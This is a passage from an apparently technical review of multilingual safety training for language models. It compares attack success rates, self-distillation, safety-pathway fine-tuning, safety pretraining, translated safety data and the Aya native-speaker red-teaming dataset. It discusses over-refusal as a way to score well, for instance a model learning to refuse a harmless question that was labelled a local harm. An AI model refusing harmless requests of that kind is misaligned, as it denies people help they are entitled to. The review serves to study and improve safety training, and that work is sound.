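A difference of one percentage point for the 8B model is weak evidence, because the paper reports only one training run per setup and runs may vary a good deal. When the team removed the English data from the balanced set and left the Polish data unchanged, the 70B model's ASR in Polish rose from 0.55% to 8.25%. Either English data is oddly important for Polish, or two runs can differ by several points in a single language. The paper also gives two figures for the released 8B model in Polish, 2.25% in one table and 13.21% in another. The 70B result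 is more convincing because the gap is larger and has the same direction in six languages.

### When a low ASR hides another problem

English-only training also made the 8B model less likely to reply in the language of the request. The abliterated model answered Slovak requests in Slovak 73.8% of the time before training and 23.4% afterwards. Its language consistency in German, Czech and Slovenian fell by 41 to 44 points (the paper's text says "nearly 40%"). The ASR still counts an English reply refusing a Slovak request as a successful refusal.

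Training in more languages didn't stop the 8B model from replying in the wrong language. Its average language consistency was 68.4% after balanced training and 68.8% after English-only training. In French, consistency dropped from 97.9% to 22.3% under balanced training, even though a twelfth of the pairs were French and the team had filtered out replies in the wrong language. The 70B model nearly always replied in the right language, whatever the training set, which is another reason to give its results more weight.

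A model can also get a low ASR by refusing too much. RefusEU has no harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. The closest check is a set of 50 everyday tasks per language, such as rephrasing a text or writing a polite request, which another model graded from 1 to 5 for correctness. In the smaller languages, the abliterated 8B model averaged 2.05 before training, 1.71 after balanced training and 1.14 after English-only training.

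Refusals of harmless tasks could explain that drop, but so could replies in the wrong language or bad writing. The grades also appear to contain a copying error, since the fluency and correctness scores for the run without English are identical in all six larger languages. Even so, a builder who saw only the ASRs would pick English-only training for the 8B model, and the correctness grades suggest that this might leave its users in the smaller languages worse off.

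### More languages or more examples

Balanced training used 12 times as many pairs as English-only training. Each run made three passes through its data, so balanced training also had about 12 times as many training steps. Among the rarer categories, it increased the number of pairs on suicide and self-harm from 35 to 420 and on hate from 48 to 576. The 70B model might have done better because it saw Slovenian, or because it saw many more examples of each harm.

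Two more runs would separate these explanations.

| | English only | 12 languages |
|---|---|---|
| About 2,890 pairs | existing run | new run, about 241 pairs per language |
| About 34,670 pairs | new run, all in English | existing run |

Reading across a row shows the effect of adding languages while keeping the amount of data the same, and reading down a column shows the effect of adding data in the same languages. All four runs should have the same number of training steps, and each needs repeating a few times so that a change like the one in Polish doesn't decide the outcome.

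The small run in 12 languages would take less work because the pairs already exist, while the team would have to generate many more English pairs for the large English run. If the small run brings the 70B model's ASR in the smaller languages close to 0.8%, then coverage matters, and a few hundred pairs per language might be enough. If the ASR stays near 9%, the number of examples is the better explanation.

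In the existing 70B runs, going from English to all six larger languages multiplied the data by six and lowered the ASR in the smaller languages from 9.06% to 5.18%. Adding the smaller languages then only doubled the data but lowered their ASR to 0.77%. This pattern looks more like an effect of language coverage than of data volume, although both changed at each step.

The 8B results hint at the opposite. Krasnodębska and colleagues trained a separate copy of the model on each language, using 2,889 pairs each time. In seven of the 11 languages other than English, the English-trained copy had a lower ASR than the copy trained in the language being tested. These included Latvian (6.2% against 8.1%) and Polish (2.0% against 3.4%). Nobody ran the same test on the 70B model, where it would be more useful because that model's replies stay in the right language.

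### Transfer from one language to another

The single-language runs also show which languages make good sources. The table's third column gives the average ASR in the 11 languages each copy wasn't trained on, and the last column gives language consistency averaged over all 12.

| Training language | ASR in that language | Average ASR in the others | Language consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.9% | 2.7% | 68% |
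| French | 1.1% | 3.7% | 50% |
| German | 1.2% | 6.2% | 44% |
| Polish | 3.4% | 8.6% | 62% |
| Czech | 1.2% | 8.9% | 59% |
| Spanish | 0.8% | 8.9% | 63% |
| Italian | 4.7% | 11.4% | 89% |
| Slovenian | 1.6% | 11.6% | 63% |
| Slovak | 5.0% | 11.7% | 65% |
| Portuguese | 4.9% | 12.1% | 85% |
| Lithuanian | 5.0% | 16.0% | 44% |
| Latvian | 8.1% | 22.0% | 60% |

Training in every language transfers to some extent, lowering the ASR from an average of 59.4% before training. But French is a weaker source than its ASR suggests. The copy trained on French had an ASR of 1.4% in Slovenian, but only 3.4% of its replies to Slovenian requests were in Slovenian. The copies trained on Italian and Portuguese replied in the user's language much more often, but had higher ASRs.

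Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that safety transfers better between related languages, and some pairs support this. Portuguese training left an average attack success rate of 12.1% in the other languages but only 2.1% in Spanish, and Spanish training left 1.9% in Portuguese. Slovak training left 4.6% in Czech. But Italian training left 12.4% in Spanish, a close relative, and Slovak training left 17.1% in Slovenian. English training left 2.4% in Czech, a better result than Slovak training achieved. A related language is a reasonable second choice when a builder wants to add one, but these results don't support using it in place of English.

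Training in Latvian or Lithuanian transferred least well to other languages. After training in Latvian, the attack success rate (ASR) in English was 35.0%, compared with 6.2% in Latvian after training in English. Latvian and Lithuanian are related, but this helped little. After training in Lithuanian, the ASR in Latvian was 13.8%, more than twice the rate after training in English.

Poor training pairs are one possible cause. In the team's hand audit, the reviewer judged only 63% of Latvian rejected replies to be dangerous, compared with 93% in English. If the rejected reply isn't unsafe, DPO has less contrast to learn from. But French and German were good sources despite similar figures of 63% and 57%. The reviewer also read the samples in machine translation, so the audit could easily have missed bad Latvian.

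A likelier explanation is that the 8B model knows these languages less well, so training in them changes less of what the model shares across languages. Ivanova's results fit this, since the directions she computed from Bashkir and Tajik affected refusal less than the English one did. RefusEU doesn't test this explanation directly. One test would be to train the model on additional ordinary Latvian text first and then repeat the run.

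### Learning from the model's own English replies

Most builders have an option between English-only data and a complete set of refusals in every language. Self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own output, needs requests in the target language but no replies. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) use it in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* to carry a model's English behaviour into other languages.

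The method runs two copies of the same model. The student sees a harmful request in, say, Bengali. The teacher, whose weights stay fixed, sees the Bengali request, the English original, and an instruction to reason in English and answer in Bengali. With the English version in front of it, the teacher is more likely to refuse. Training then makes the student's predictions for each next token match the teacher's. For a request *x*, its English version *x_EN* and the instruction *c*, the loss for a reply *y* is the average over its tokens of

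*w_t* · KL( π(· | *x*, *y*_<t) ‖ π₀(· | *x*, *x_EN*, *c*, *y*_<t) )

where π is the student, π₀ is the teacher, and *y*_<t is the part of the reply before token *t*. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two sets of predictions are and is zero when they match.

The weight *w_t* concentrates training on the tokens that decide whether a reply is a refusal. It equals the teacher's certainty multiplied by one minus the probability that the student gives the teacher's preferred token. If the teacher's certainty is 0.9 and the student gives that token a probability of 0.1, the weight is 0.9 × (1 − 0.1), or 0.81. If the student gives it 0.95, the weight is only 0.045, and the token barely affects training. The method then rescales the weights to average 1 across the reply.

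Qin and colleagues trained on requests in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali and tested in ten languages. For Llama 3 8B, the average attack success rate (ASR) on MultiJail fell from 21.2% to 2.0%. It fell from 69.5% to 4.1% in Swahili and from 39.4% to 5.1% in Javanese, although the training requests included neither language. With ordinary DPO, the Swahili ASR was still 53.3%. These ASRs count both unsafe and invalid replies as failures, so they aren't directly comparable with RefusEU's.

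The student model has to be able to write the language. Qwen3-8B's combined rate of unsafe and invalid replies in Swahili fell from 94.9% before training to 63.8% after the better of two versions of the method. Unsafe replies accounted for only 6.7 points of the remaining rate, and invalid replies for 57.1. The model often reasoned safely in English and then failed to produce a usable answer in Swahili.

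Llama 3's score on a multilingual knowledge test stayed at 48.2% when the team gave the teacher the English request and the reasoning instruction. When they instead gave the teacher a correct refusal to copy, the score fell to 18.6%. Languages other than English can also serve as the source. Qwen3-8B's average ASR was 10.7% when it learned from its Chinese behaviour and 9.9% when it learned from its English behaviour.

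Reply data for self-distillation reportedly costs nothing, compared with $650 for supervised fine-tuning and $1,200 for preference methods. A builder still has to pay for good translations of the requests, and a mistranslation could pair a harmless question with a refusal. The model must also already refuse reliably in English. Self-distillation can't pass on a refusal that the teacher wouldn't give, so if the model misses a local harm in English, this training probably won't fix that.

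### Training only the parts that languages share

Miao and colleagues change only a small part of the model. They first look for safety neurons, individual units that contribute strongly to refusals of harmful requests but not to ordinary answers. They then link two neurons in neighbouring layers if they tend to be active together on harmful requests, or if changing the first alters the second. A set of these links is called a safety pathway, and the links common to English and another language are their shared pathway.

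To test whether the shared pathways matter, the team replaced the activity of their neurons with the average activity on harmless requests. For Qwen3-8B, the attack success rate in languages other than English on another translated benchmark, AdvBench-x, rose from 32.5% to 91.7%. Doing the same to an equal number of random links changed almost nothing. This is good evidence that refusals in several languages depend on some of the same neurons.

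The training step is supervised fine-tuning on harmful requests and refusals in English, plus translations of both. It updates only the weights in the English pathway, 0.46% to 0.71% of all weights. Llama 3.1 8B's average attack success rate on MultiJail across English, Chinese, Korean, Bengali and Swahili fell from 34.9% to 4.6%, but the rate in Bengali was still 10.8% after training. Over-refusal on XSTest fell for two of the models but rose from 1.6% to 5.6% for Qwen3-8B.

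The paper also explains when English data should carry over. Let *g_EN* be the push that English safety data gives to the weights in the shared pathway, and *g_L* the push from data in language *L*. After one small training step, the loss in language *L* changes by roughly

−η ( *g_L* · *g_EN* + α |*g_L*|² )

where η is the size of the step and α is the weight given to the data in language *L*. A negative change is an improvement.

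With English data alone, α is zero, so the effect on language *L* depends on the sign of the dot product of *g_EN* and *g_L*. For example, if *g_EN* is (2, 1) and *g_L* is (−1, 1), their dot product is −1, and English training makes language *L* slightly worse. Adding data in language *L* with α = 1 adds 2, so the total becomes 1 and the loss falls. This second term can never be negative, so including some data in the target language helps protect against harm from English training. A difference in the dot product could explain why Gemma improved with English data alone and Qwen3-8B didn't, although the formula describes a single small step and a real run has thousands.

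Safety training in other languages can also protect the target language. The team trained Gemma on all the languages except one, then tested it on the one they had left out. Across five languages tested this way, the average attack success rate (ASR) on MultiJail fell from 10.1% to 3.9%. Nepali improved from 13.7% to 2.9%, although the paper elsewhere suggests that languages like Nepali may rely more on data of their own. Bengali improved less, from 13.0% to 7.3%, and another table in the same paper puts untrained Gemma's ASR in Bengali at 20.3% instead of 13.0%, a discrepancy about as large as the improvement.

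Shared-pathway training needs more data in the target language than self-distillation does, because it uses translated refusals as well as translated requests. But unlike self-distillation, it doesn't require a model that can already write good refusals in that language. Both methods require access to the weights, and both start from translated requests, so neither adds examples of harms specific to the places where the language is spoken.

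### Adding refusals during pretraining

All of these methods work on a finished model. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, argue that this is too late, because later training covers up what a model has learned from harmful text but doesn't remove it. They trained SafeLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, on web text they had first scored for harm.

The team rewrote moderately harmful pages as educational text and turned the worst pages into conversations in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other politely refuses. Each refusal gives a reason and, where possible, suggests an alternative. They often replaced "User" and "Assistant" with personal names or jobs, so that the model would train on refusals in many settings. They also rewrote the refusals as moral lessons in the style of web articles.

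To measure the effect of each addition, the team gave every model the same kind of safety training after pretraining, then fine-tuned it on school math problems and tested its refusals again.

| Pretraining data | ASR after the mathematics training |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| With rewritten harmful pages | 33.6% |
| With refusal conversations as well | 25.1% |
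| With moral lessons as well | 20.0% |

The refusal conversations account for a drop of 8.5 points, though the figure might have been different if the team had added them first. Marking harmful passages with a special tag, and steering the model away from text likely to need the tag, lowered the attack success rate to 8.4%. The paper's introduction mentions a modest rise in over-refusal, but its results section reports none on 300 harmless requests.

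Before the mathematics training, all the models had an attack success rate (ASR) near zero. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found the same on plain harmful requests for SafeLM, for the paper's own model and for one with only the usual later safety training. Pretraining therefore mostly helps refusals survive attacks and further training. That could matter to someone who trains an open model on ordinary text in their own language, since such training may weaken its refusals even if none of the text is harmful.

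The best stage to introduce safety data is less clear. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) reuses the SafeLM data, including the refusal conversations, and varies when training on it begins. Models that started on this data midway through pretraining were the safest under normal use. Starting at the beginning of pretraining was best only with the extra steering.

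All three studies pretrain on FineWeb or its educational subset, both made up of English web pages, and none reports a test in another language. Their results may not carry over easily to other languages. The refusal conversations are converted from real harmful pages, and a language with few web pages has few harmful ones to convert. The midpoint that worked in English could also be too early for Swahili if the model has seen too little Swahili by then to follow the requests.

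Li and colleagues use a method that might be easier to extend. They insert a short label after every passage of up to about 100 words, marking it as safe or as a particular kind of harm, and the model learns to produce these labels as it writes, so nobody has to write refusals. A small version of the multilingual judge Qwen3Guard assigns the labels, so the same pipeline could in principle label Swahili text, but it would repeat any mistakes the judge makes in Swahili.

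A team that builds on someone else's model can choose only among methods that come after pretraining. A developer who controls pretraining could run a useful trial with small models, pretraining them all on the same English and Swahili text, with refusal conversations added in English only, in both languages, or not at all. Each model would then get the same safety training, followed by some ordinary Swahili fine-tuning, and speakers would check its refusals in both languages.

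## Translating English safety data

Self-distillation and shared-pathway training both need the same requests in English and the target language. Translation is the quickest way to get them, and it is cheap. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2023, *All Languages Matter*) spent $3,000 on two rounds of professional proofreading for XSafety, a benchmark of 2,800 queries in each of ten languages. The proofreading cost about 12 cents for each of the 25,200 translated queries.

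Translation also gives every language the same content. ChatGPT gave unsafe replies to 1.0% of XSafety's English queries and 37.4% of the Bengali ones, and harder Bengali questions can't be the reason, because the questions are the same. Hu and colleagues couldn't rule this out in Singapore, where the English and Singlish statements didn't match. (ChatGPT also judged XSafety's replies, after Google Translate had put them into English, so the scoring could still account for part of the gap.)

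Because translated data has matching content, a dataset builder gets the same number of records per category in every language, with the English labels already attached. The main problem is that those labels may no longer be correct after translation.

### From selection to relabelling

XSafety draws 13 of its 14 safety issues from a Chinese benchmark and one, on everyday physical safety, from an English benchmark. Most of its English queries are therefore translations. Zhang and colleagues found a reversal on XSafety, where some closed models were more vulnerable in English. Since most of the English queries were translated, this can't be because English speakers wrote them. Translation quality might still explain it, as Chinese may translate better into English than into Bengali.

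When selecting queries, Wang and colleagues removed those tied to China by hand and kept 200 per issue. One removed query asked how to improve the "overall quality" of migrants to Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou so that crime would fall. Chinese safety data ought to cover queries that blame migrants for crime, but this one makes little sense in Bengali. Removing such queries makes the rest easier to translate, but the dataset loses examples of local harms before translation starts.

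Google Translate produced the other nine versions. A builder can then check the translations with little effort by having a second system translate each prompt back into English and comparing the result with the original. Software can compare the two English sentences by turning them into lists of numbers and calculating their cosine similarity, which is close to 1 when the meanings are close.

A low similarity score can come from a mistake or from very good Arabic, and an Arabic speaker has to read the prompt to find out which. Yang, Dan and colleagues (2025), in *MrGuard*, asked GPT-4o-mini to fill its versions of English prompts with slang and local references, then translated them back. They treated prompts with a similarity above 0.85 as easy and those at 0.7 or below as hard, reasoning that natural local phrasing is difficult to translate.

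For the smallest languages, translation back into English may be the step that fails. According to *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026), language models translating Dinka and Kanuri into English often invented content, and in medical conversations they sometimes invented the whole translation. Some of the invented text was racist or violent, so a harmless Kanuri prompt could become harmful in English.

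After translation, XSafety's professional translators proofread the data twice, changing 15.5% of it in the first round and 3.4% in the second. Wang and colleagues then inspected a random 10% and reported a pass rate above 99%. The drop in corrections between rounds makes this believable. If each round caught the same share of the remaining errors, that share was about 78%, and roughly 1% of the translations would still have an error after the second round.

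That estimate covers only the errors that proofreaders look for. Suppose an English prompt labeled "harassment" asks for a speech that humiliates a colleague, and the translation uses a milder verb that can also mean "tease". The back-translation, "make fun of", looks close enough to the original, and a proofreader who compares the two texts may also accept the translation. But a speaker who sees only the translation could reasonably read it as a request for a friendly roast and label it harmless.

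Relabelling should be a separate step, done by people who haven't seen the English text or its label. Wang and colleagues did part of this for XSafety by asking proofreaders to adjust any sentence that didn't represent a harm in the target culture. This partly localised the data, but it also made the match between languages a little looser. When no adjustment would make the label correct, the dataset builder should relabel the prompt or discard it.

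### Where translations fail

Abuse often gets weaker in translation. In *LionGuard 2*, Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to translate Singlish comments into Malay and Tamil. After reading some of the translations, they suspected that the model was losing the toxicity or misunderstanding the context. Safety training may contribute, since it teaches chat models to avoid writing insults.

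Other errors reverse the meaning. *TIGQA* (2024), a question-answering dataset in Tigrinya, reports that machine translation replaced many words with their opposites, such as "finish" for "start". In safety data, this kind of error could turn a question about ending a fight into one about starting it but leave the "harmless" label unchanged.

Digital Trends, summarising a report by Rest of World, describes Tigrinya machine translation that confused smallpox with syphilis and turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". In a safety dataset, the second error would change an ordinary medical question into one about poisoning.

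Digital Trends doesn't name the research behind these examples. One likely source is *Viability of Machine Translation for Healthcare in Low-Resourced Languages*, by Nigatu, Mehandru and colleagues, which classifies the errors a public translation system makes on medical text in Amharic and Tigrinya. Another candidate is *Error Analysis of Tigrinya*, which evaluates Google Translate, Microsoft Translator and Lesan. Without a confirmed source, the two errors illustrate what can go wrong but can't be used to estimate how often it does.

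Better-resourced languages have similar problems. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) lists a Slovenian question about moral judgement in which two different answers became identical, so a model could pick the correct one only by chance. In a Danish arithmetic problem, two miles became three kilometres. A similar error in a question about a drug dose could turn a safe dose into a dangerous one, or the reverse.

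A correct translation can still be a poor training example. One of MrGuard's sample prompts asks for the home address of an American film actor, and the Chinese versions ask about the same actor. The request is still a breach of privacy, but someone in Chengdu is more likely to ask about a former partner or a local singer. Azmi and colleagues fixed this kind of problem in Indonesian by replacing the foreign details.

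Translated text can also miss how people express themselves in the target language. *MedErrBench* (2026), which tests whether models can spot mistakes in medical notes, translated Chinese notes into English and Arabic. Most models did worse on the translations, above all in Arabic. The paper concludes that translated data misses expressions and error patterns specific to Arabic. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because scores would also drop if the models were simply weaker in Arabic.

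Even a perfectly translated reply can give medical advice that is wrong for the reader's country. *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (2026) judges medical answers in Hausa against Nigeria's national treatment guidelines, which specify first-line drugs, prohibited drugs and the symptoms that require immediate referral. An English reply based on American practice could recommend a drug that these guidelines prohibit, and proofreading the translation would not correct the error.

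When a chat model refuses to translate a harmful request, the refusal can end up in the dataset in place of the translated prompt unless somebody checks. Refusals are likely to be most common for the worst harms, so dropping the failed items may remove most of a category. Counting the losses by category shows whether this has happened. Dedicated translation systems are less likely to refuse, and harmless templates like those of Neuwinger and colleagues avoid the problem.

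### How PolyGuard translated at scale

Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained PolyGuard, one of the judge models that filtered RefusEU, on 1.91 million records in 17 languages. About 1.47 million come from machine translation of WildGuardMix, an English safety dataset, which is far more text than people can proofread. Another 0.43 million are real conversations between people and chatbots.

The team used TowerInstruct, an open translation model, for the nine languages it supports and NLLB, Meta's translation model, for the other seven. They split long texts into pieces and translated each piece separately. For the test set they used GPT-4o, which translated each text, criticised its own translation and then revised it.

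Translation quality depended heavily on the choice of translator. GPT-4o graded translations of 1,725 English prompts and rated 401 of NLLB's Chinese translations as bad, compared with 162 of TowerInstruct's. In Hindi, which TowerInstruct doesn't support, GPT-4o rated 1,691 of TowerInstruct's translations as bad, compared with 69 of NLLB's.

Replies translated worse than prompts. GPT-4o rated 1,499 of TowerInstruct's French prompts (87%) as entirely correct, but only 481 of its French replies (28%). Most of the other replies had only a few errors. Much of the difference is probably because replies are longer, which gives a translator more chances to make a mistake. The difference is still a good reason to translate the prompts and produce the replies some other way.

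Kumar and colleagues labelled only the English version of each translated record, then applied the same labels to its translations. They combined labels from Llama Guard 3, GPT-4o and the original WildGuardMix data, and used a larger Llama model to settle disagreements. GPT-4o labelled the real conversations separately.

The team trained each model on the translations alone, on the real conversations alone, and on both, to see what each source added. The table gives F1 scores.

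| Model | Test | Translations only (1.47M) | Real conversations only (0.43M) | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | PolyGuard's own | 84.95 | 64.69 | 83.79 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Outside benchmarks | 74.56 | 74.63 | 74.88 |
| Ministral 8B | PolyGuard's own | 84.32 | 63.11 | 83.44 |
| Ministral 8B | Outside benchmarks | 73.86 | 75.35 | 73.87 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | PolyGuard's own | 82.22 | 59.4 | 80.06 |
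| Qwen2.5 0.5B | Outside benchmarks | 69.99 | 65.08 | 70.35 |

PolyGuard's own test consists of translations from WildGuardMix, so it favours a model trained on more translations from that dataset. On the outside benchmarks, the two larger models did about as well when trained on real conversations as when trained on more than three times as many translations. The smallest model did better with the translations. Real conversations may be more useful per record, but this comparison can't establish that, because each figure comes from one run and the real conversations contain more sexual content than the translations.

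Removing bad translations from the training data improved Ministral on most tests but made Qwen2.5 7B worse. Kumar and colleagues suggest that bad translations resemble the messy text in safety benchmarks. A small classifier, trained to imitate GPT-4o's quality grades, picked out the translations to remove, but it missed about a quarter of the bad ones in its own validation data. Filtering also leaves less data to train on. For both reasons, the test is weak evidence of what careful proofreading would achieve.

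Filtering worked better in a Hindi project by Paul and colleagues, which Lemofouet and colleagues describe. The project translated preference data with a large Llama model that keeps code and formulas intact, then filtered the output for quality. Training on 40,000 filtered records matched or beat training on 200,000 unfiltered ones. But this was general alignment data, and an automatic quality score could easily miss an insult that translation has made polite.

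### Asking people whether the label survived

For PolyGuard, three annotators rated the translation quality of each of 50 records per language. Scores averaged 81 out of 100, ranging from 76 for Japanese to 85 for Hindi. The annotators also labelled each English text and its translation as harmful or safe. Agreement between the majority labels for the two versions averaged 0.94 on Krippendorff's α, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

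With 50 records split evenly between harmful and safe, an α of 0.96 means that one label changed, and the Japanese α of 0.76 means that about six did. Across all 16 languages, roughly 3% of the labels changed. If the same rate held in the training data, about 40,000 translations would have the wrong label.

The true rate could be higher because the same people labelled both versions, and someone who has just called the English text harmful will tend to say the same about the translation. The annotators also disagreed a good deal with each other about what was harmful. The paper reports an average α of 0.46, but its figures for each language average only about 0.41. A fairer test would have a separate group label the translations.

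For MrGuard, Yang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to translate 2,000 English prompts into each of four languages. They then used the same model to classify each translation and discarded those where the result conflicted with the original label. This automates the relabelling step, but a model that misinterprets an insult when translating it may make the same mistake when classifying it.

Volunteers also checked the output. One native speaker each for Arabic, Chinese and Russian rated 100 sentences from 0 to 2. A score of 0 meant the safety label had changed, 1 meant the label still held but most of the meaning had changed, and 2 meant both were preserved. "Local" versions replace details with ones from the target culture, and "challenging" versions are meant to be hard to translate back.

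| Version | Arabic | Chinese | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain translation | 1.98 | 1.75 | 1.90 |
| Local | 1.67 | 1.73 | 1.91 |
| Challenging | 1.32 | 1.58 | 1.75 |

Plain translation did very well in Arabic and less well in Chinese. Scores for localised prompts fell sharply in Arabic and hardly changed in the other two languages. Part of that fall is intended, because localising a prompt is supposed to change some of its meaning.

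An average on this scale doesn't show how many labels changed. The 1.32 for challenging Arabic could mean that 34% of the sentences lost their label and the rest were fine, or that all of them kept their label and 68% changed in meaning. These outcomes would require quite different decisions about the data. Reporting the number of zeros would show which happened, as would scoring the label and the meaning separately.

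### The claim that translated data lowers performance

In their August 2026 review, Lemofouet and colleagues write that naively translated training data reduces performance, citing Tan and colleagues. The claim is accurate for the experiment behind it, but that experiment is much narrower than the claim suggests.

LionGuard 2 is a moderation classifier that Singapore's government uses to flag harmful text. An OpenAI model turns each text into a list of numbers, which a small network learns to classify as safe or unsafe. To improve its performance in Malay and Tamil, Tan and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini translate their Singlish training data into both languages. They then trained several versions and tested each on Tamil text from three Singaporean benchmarks. The scores are again F1.

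| Training data | RabakBench | SGHateCheck | SGToxicGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singlish and some English (final version) | 66.5 | 64.5 | 71.5 |
| Singlish only | 50.9 | 45.6 | 30.0 |
| Singlish plus Malay and Tamil translations | 23.1 | 36.5 | 23.1 |
| Tamil translations only | 21.2 | 21.3 | 9.2 |

The second and third rows show that adding the translations lowered performance by 7 to 28 points, even though the classifier was now trained on Tamil as well as tested on it. Such a large drop suggests that the translations were misleading. For example, if they kept the labels of the Singlish originals, an insult softened in translation would train the classifier to treat polite Tamil as harmful.

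The experiment didn't control for the quality or quantity of the training data. Tan and colleagues don't give the size of each training set, but adding two translated copies of the Singlish data would roughly triple the number of texts without adding new content. None of the versions used proofread translations or comments by Tamil speakers. The results therefore can't separate the effect of translation itself from that of bad translation.

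The source text was also unusually hard to translate because Singlish mixes several languages and uses a lot of slang. English safety prompts are mostly plainer. Every embedding model the team tried (a model that turns text into numbers) was weak in Tamil, so the result may not extend to Malay, for which the comparison gives no scores.

A better test would start with 2,000 English requests and build three Tamil training sets: a raw machine translation, a proofread and relabelled translation, and requests written by Tamil speakers on the same subjects. Researchers would train a copy of the same model on each set and test it on new text written by Tamil speakers. If the proofread set worked nearly as well as the one Tamil speakers wrote, developers could keep translating English data as long as they paid for proofreading and relabelling.

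Until someone runs it, the evidence supports a warning against unchecked translations of slang and abuse, but not avoiding translated data altogether. PolyGuard is a fairly strong counterexample to avoiding it, since most of its training data is translated and it outperformed other open judge models on most of the tests its makers ran.

### When translation is good enough

Translation is adequate when the harm is the same everywhere and the user states plainly what they want to do, as in requests for help making a weapon, breaking into a car or stealing card details. These requests are also worth translating because Zhang and colleagues found the largest language-specific gaps on physical harms such as theft and weapons.

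Translated English data is a poor source for hate and harassment, where the harm depends on the exact wording and slurs often have no equivalent. Defamation and elections depend on local law and politics. For medical and legal advice, the question may translate well, but the reply has to follow local rules. Self-harm is harder to classify because a direct question translates easily, but a hint in a local idiom may not.

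This sorting is partly guesswork, because PolyGuard and MrGuard report their human ratings by language and not by type of harm. A builder can check it for each category by giving translated prompts to speakers who haven't seen the English, and asking them:

- **Is this request harmful?** If their answers often differ from the English label, the category needs relabelling, or new prompts from speakers.
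- **Would anyone here write it this way?** If not, the prompts need local details or more natural wording.
- **Would the right reply be the same here?** If not, the builder can keep the translated request but needs a locally written reply.

The sample has to be large enough to reveal rare errors. PolyGuard's 50 French records contained no changed labels, but the true error rate could still be as high as about 6%. To be reasonably confident that fewer than 1% of the labels in a category have changed, speakers would need to read about 300 prompts in that category and find no changed labels.

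## Having native speakers write the data

For harms that depend on wording or local politics, such as hate and election rumours, a builder can pay speakers of the language to write requests directly instead of starting from English. Native writers start from local situations, so they can write requests that no English prompt would have led to. Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024), in *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, collected a request from a Filipino writer about keeping the Badjao, an indigenous people of the Philippines, out of school. Native writers also use the dialects, spellings and scripts they would use with a chatbot. Rewording translated questions, as in LoDNA, provides local phrasing but doesn't add new subjects.

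Having native speakers write the data costs much more than translating it. Two recent projects in Southeast Asia paid $18 an hour. At that rate, the 12 cents XSafety spent on proofreading each query would pay for 24 seconds of a writer's time. Writers also have to invent abuse, sometimes against people like their neighbours.

The results are also harder to compare across languages. If Hindi and French speakers each write their own prompts, a higher attack success rate in Hindi may only mean that the Hindi writers asked for worse things.

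### Aya's early experiment

Aakanksha and colleagues, at the AI company Cohere, published their experiment in June 2024. They paid native speakers of English, Hindi, French, Spanish, Russian, Arabic, Serbian and Filipino to write harmful prompts in nine categories, including self-harm, hate speech and harassment. The resulting Aya red-teaming dataset has 7,419 prompts, between 782 and 1,009 per language. (Red-teaming means trying to make a model misbehave in order to find its faults.)

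For each prompt, the writer recorded the dialect and alphabet, translated the text into English without software, and chose the harm categories. The writer then marked the harm as global if it applied everywhere, or local if it applied only in particular cultures or languages. Writers marked 34% of the prompts as local, but the share ranged from 19% in Arabic to 49% in Filipino. Labeling errors probably explain some of that range, since many earlier submissions got this label wrong, according to the guidelines.

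The "local harm" label also covers different kinds of problems. The guidelines give a Punjabi question about using marijuana as one example, because some countries allow it. Another is a mother who asks in Persian how to keep her "little monkey" healthy, since the endearment is very offensive in Persian. The model should surely answer the mother, perhaps with a note about the phrase. If a builder paired every "local harm" prompt with a refusal, the model would learn to refuse questions like hers.

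Native speakers wrote only a small part of the text used for training. Aakanksha and colleagues took 100 prompts per language, half global and half local, and had Cohere's Command R+ model rephrase them. Command R+ and another model, Aya 23, wrote competing replies, and GPT-4 picked the better one. This produced 5,457 safety examples. The experiment therefore tests synthetic data based on native speakers' prompts.

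The team trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Aya 23 in six of the eight languages, leaving out Serbian and Filipino. They tried three mixtures:

- safety examples only
- 15% safety examples, with 30,000 general ones
- general examples only, about 60,000 of them

With the 15% mixture, supervised fine-tuning cut the share of harmful replies from 31% to 14%, and applying DPO afterwards left it at 14%. According to GPT-4, the model trained with both also answered ordinary requests better than the original model 71% of the time. DPO without prior fine-tuning left 22% of replies harmful.

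### Whether one kind of harm helps with the other

The team trained separate copies of the model on global examples only, local examples only, or both. The table gives the share of replies that GPT-4 judged harmful for the 15% mixture. Before training, the rates were about 26% on local prompts and 36% on global ones.

| Safety examples used | Fine-tuning, local prompts | Fine-tuning, global prompts | DPO, local prompts | DPO, global prompts |
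|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global only | 11.4% | 12.7% | 10.7% | 12.2% |
| Local only | 10.9% | 11.0% | 7.6% | 8.0% |
| Both | 10.5% | 12.6% | 10.6% | 12.9% |

Training on either global or local examples reduced harmful replies to prompts of the other kind. Global examples alone cut harmful replies to local prompts by more than half, which helps builders who can only afford translations.

More surprisingly, local examples did better than global ones even on global prompts. One plausible reason is that a local prompt often contains a global harm as well. A model trained on a request to threaten a particular minority learns about threats in general as well as about that minority, which a general request would not cover.

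But the advantage is large only with DPO. Oddly, adding global examples to the local ones made the DPO model worse on both kinds of prompt. This could be a real effect of the mixture or just variation between training runs.

The use of GPT-4 as the judge is a bigger worry. Native speakers also rated a sample of replies, and they found 57% harmful for the original model, compared with GPT-4's 31%, and 31% harmful for the DPO version, compared with GPT-4's 14%. They ranked the models in the same order as GPT-4, so the overall improvement holds up. But they didn't rate the local-only copies, so only GPT-4's ratings support those copies' lead of three or four points. If GPT-4 misses more harm in local replies than in global ones, as Aakanksha and colleagues consider possible, the local columns look better than they should.

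The average also hides a failure in French, where harmful replies to local prompts increased after training on both kinds.

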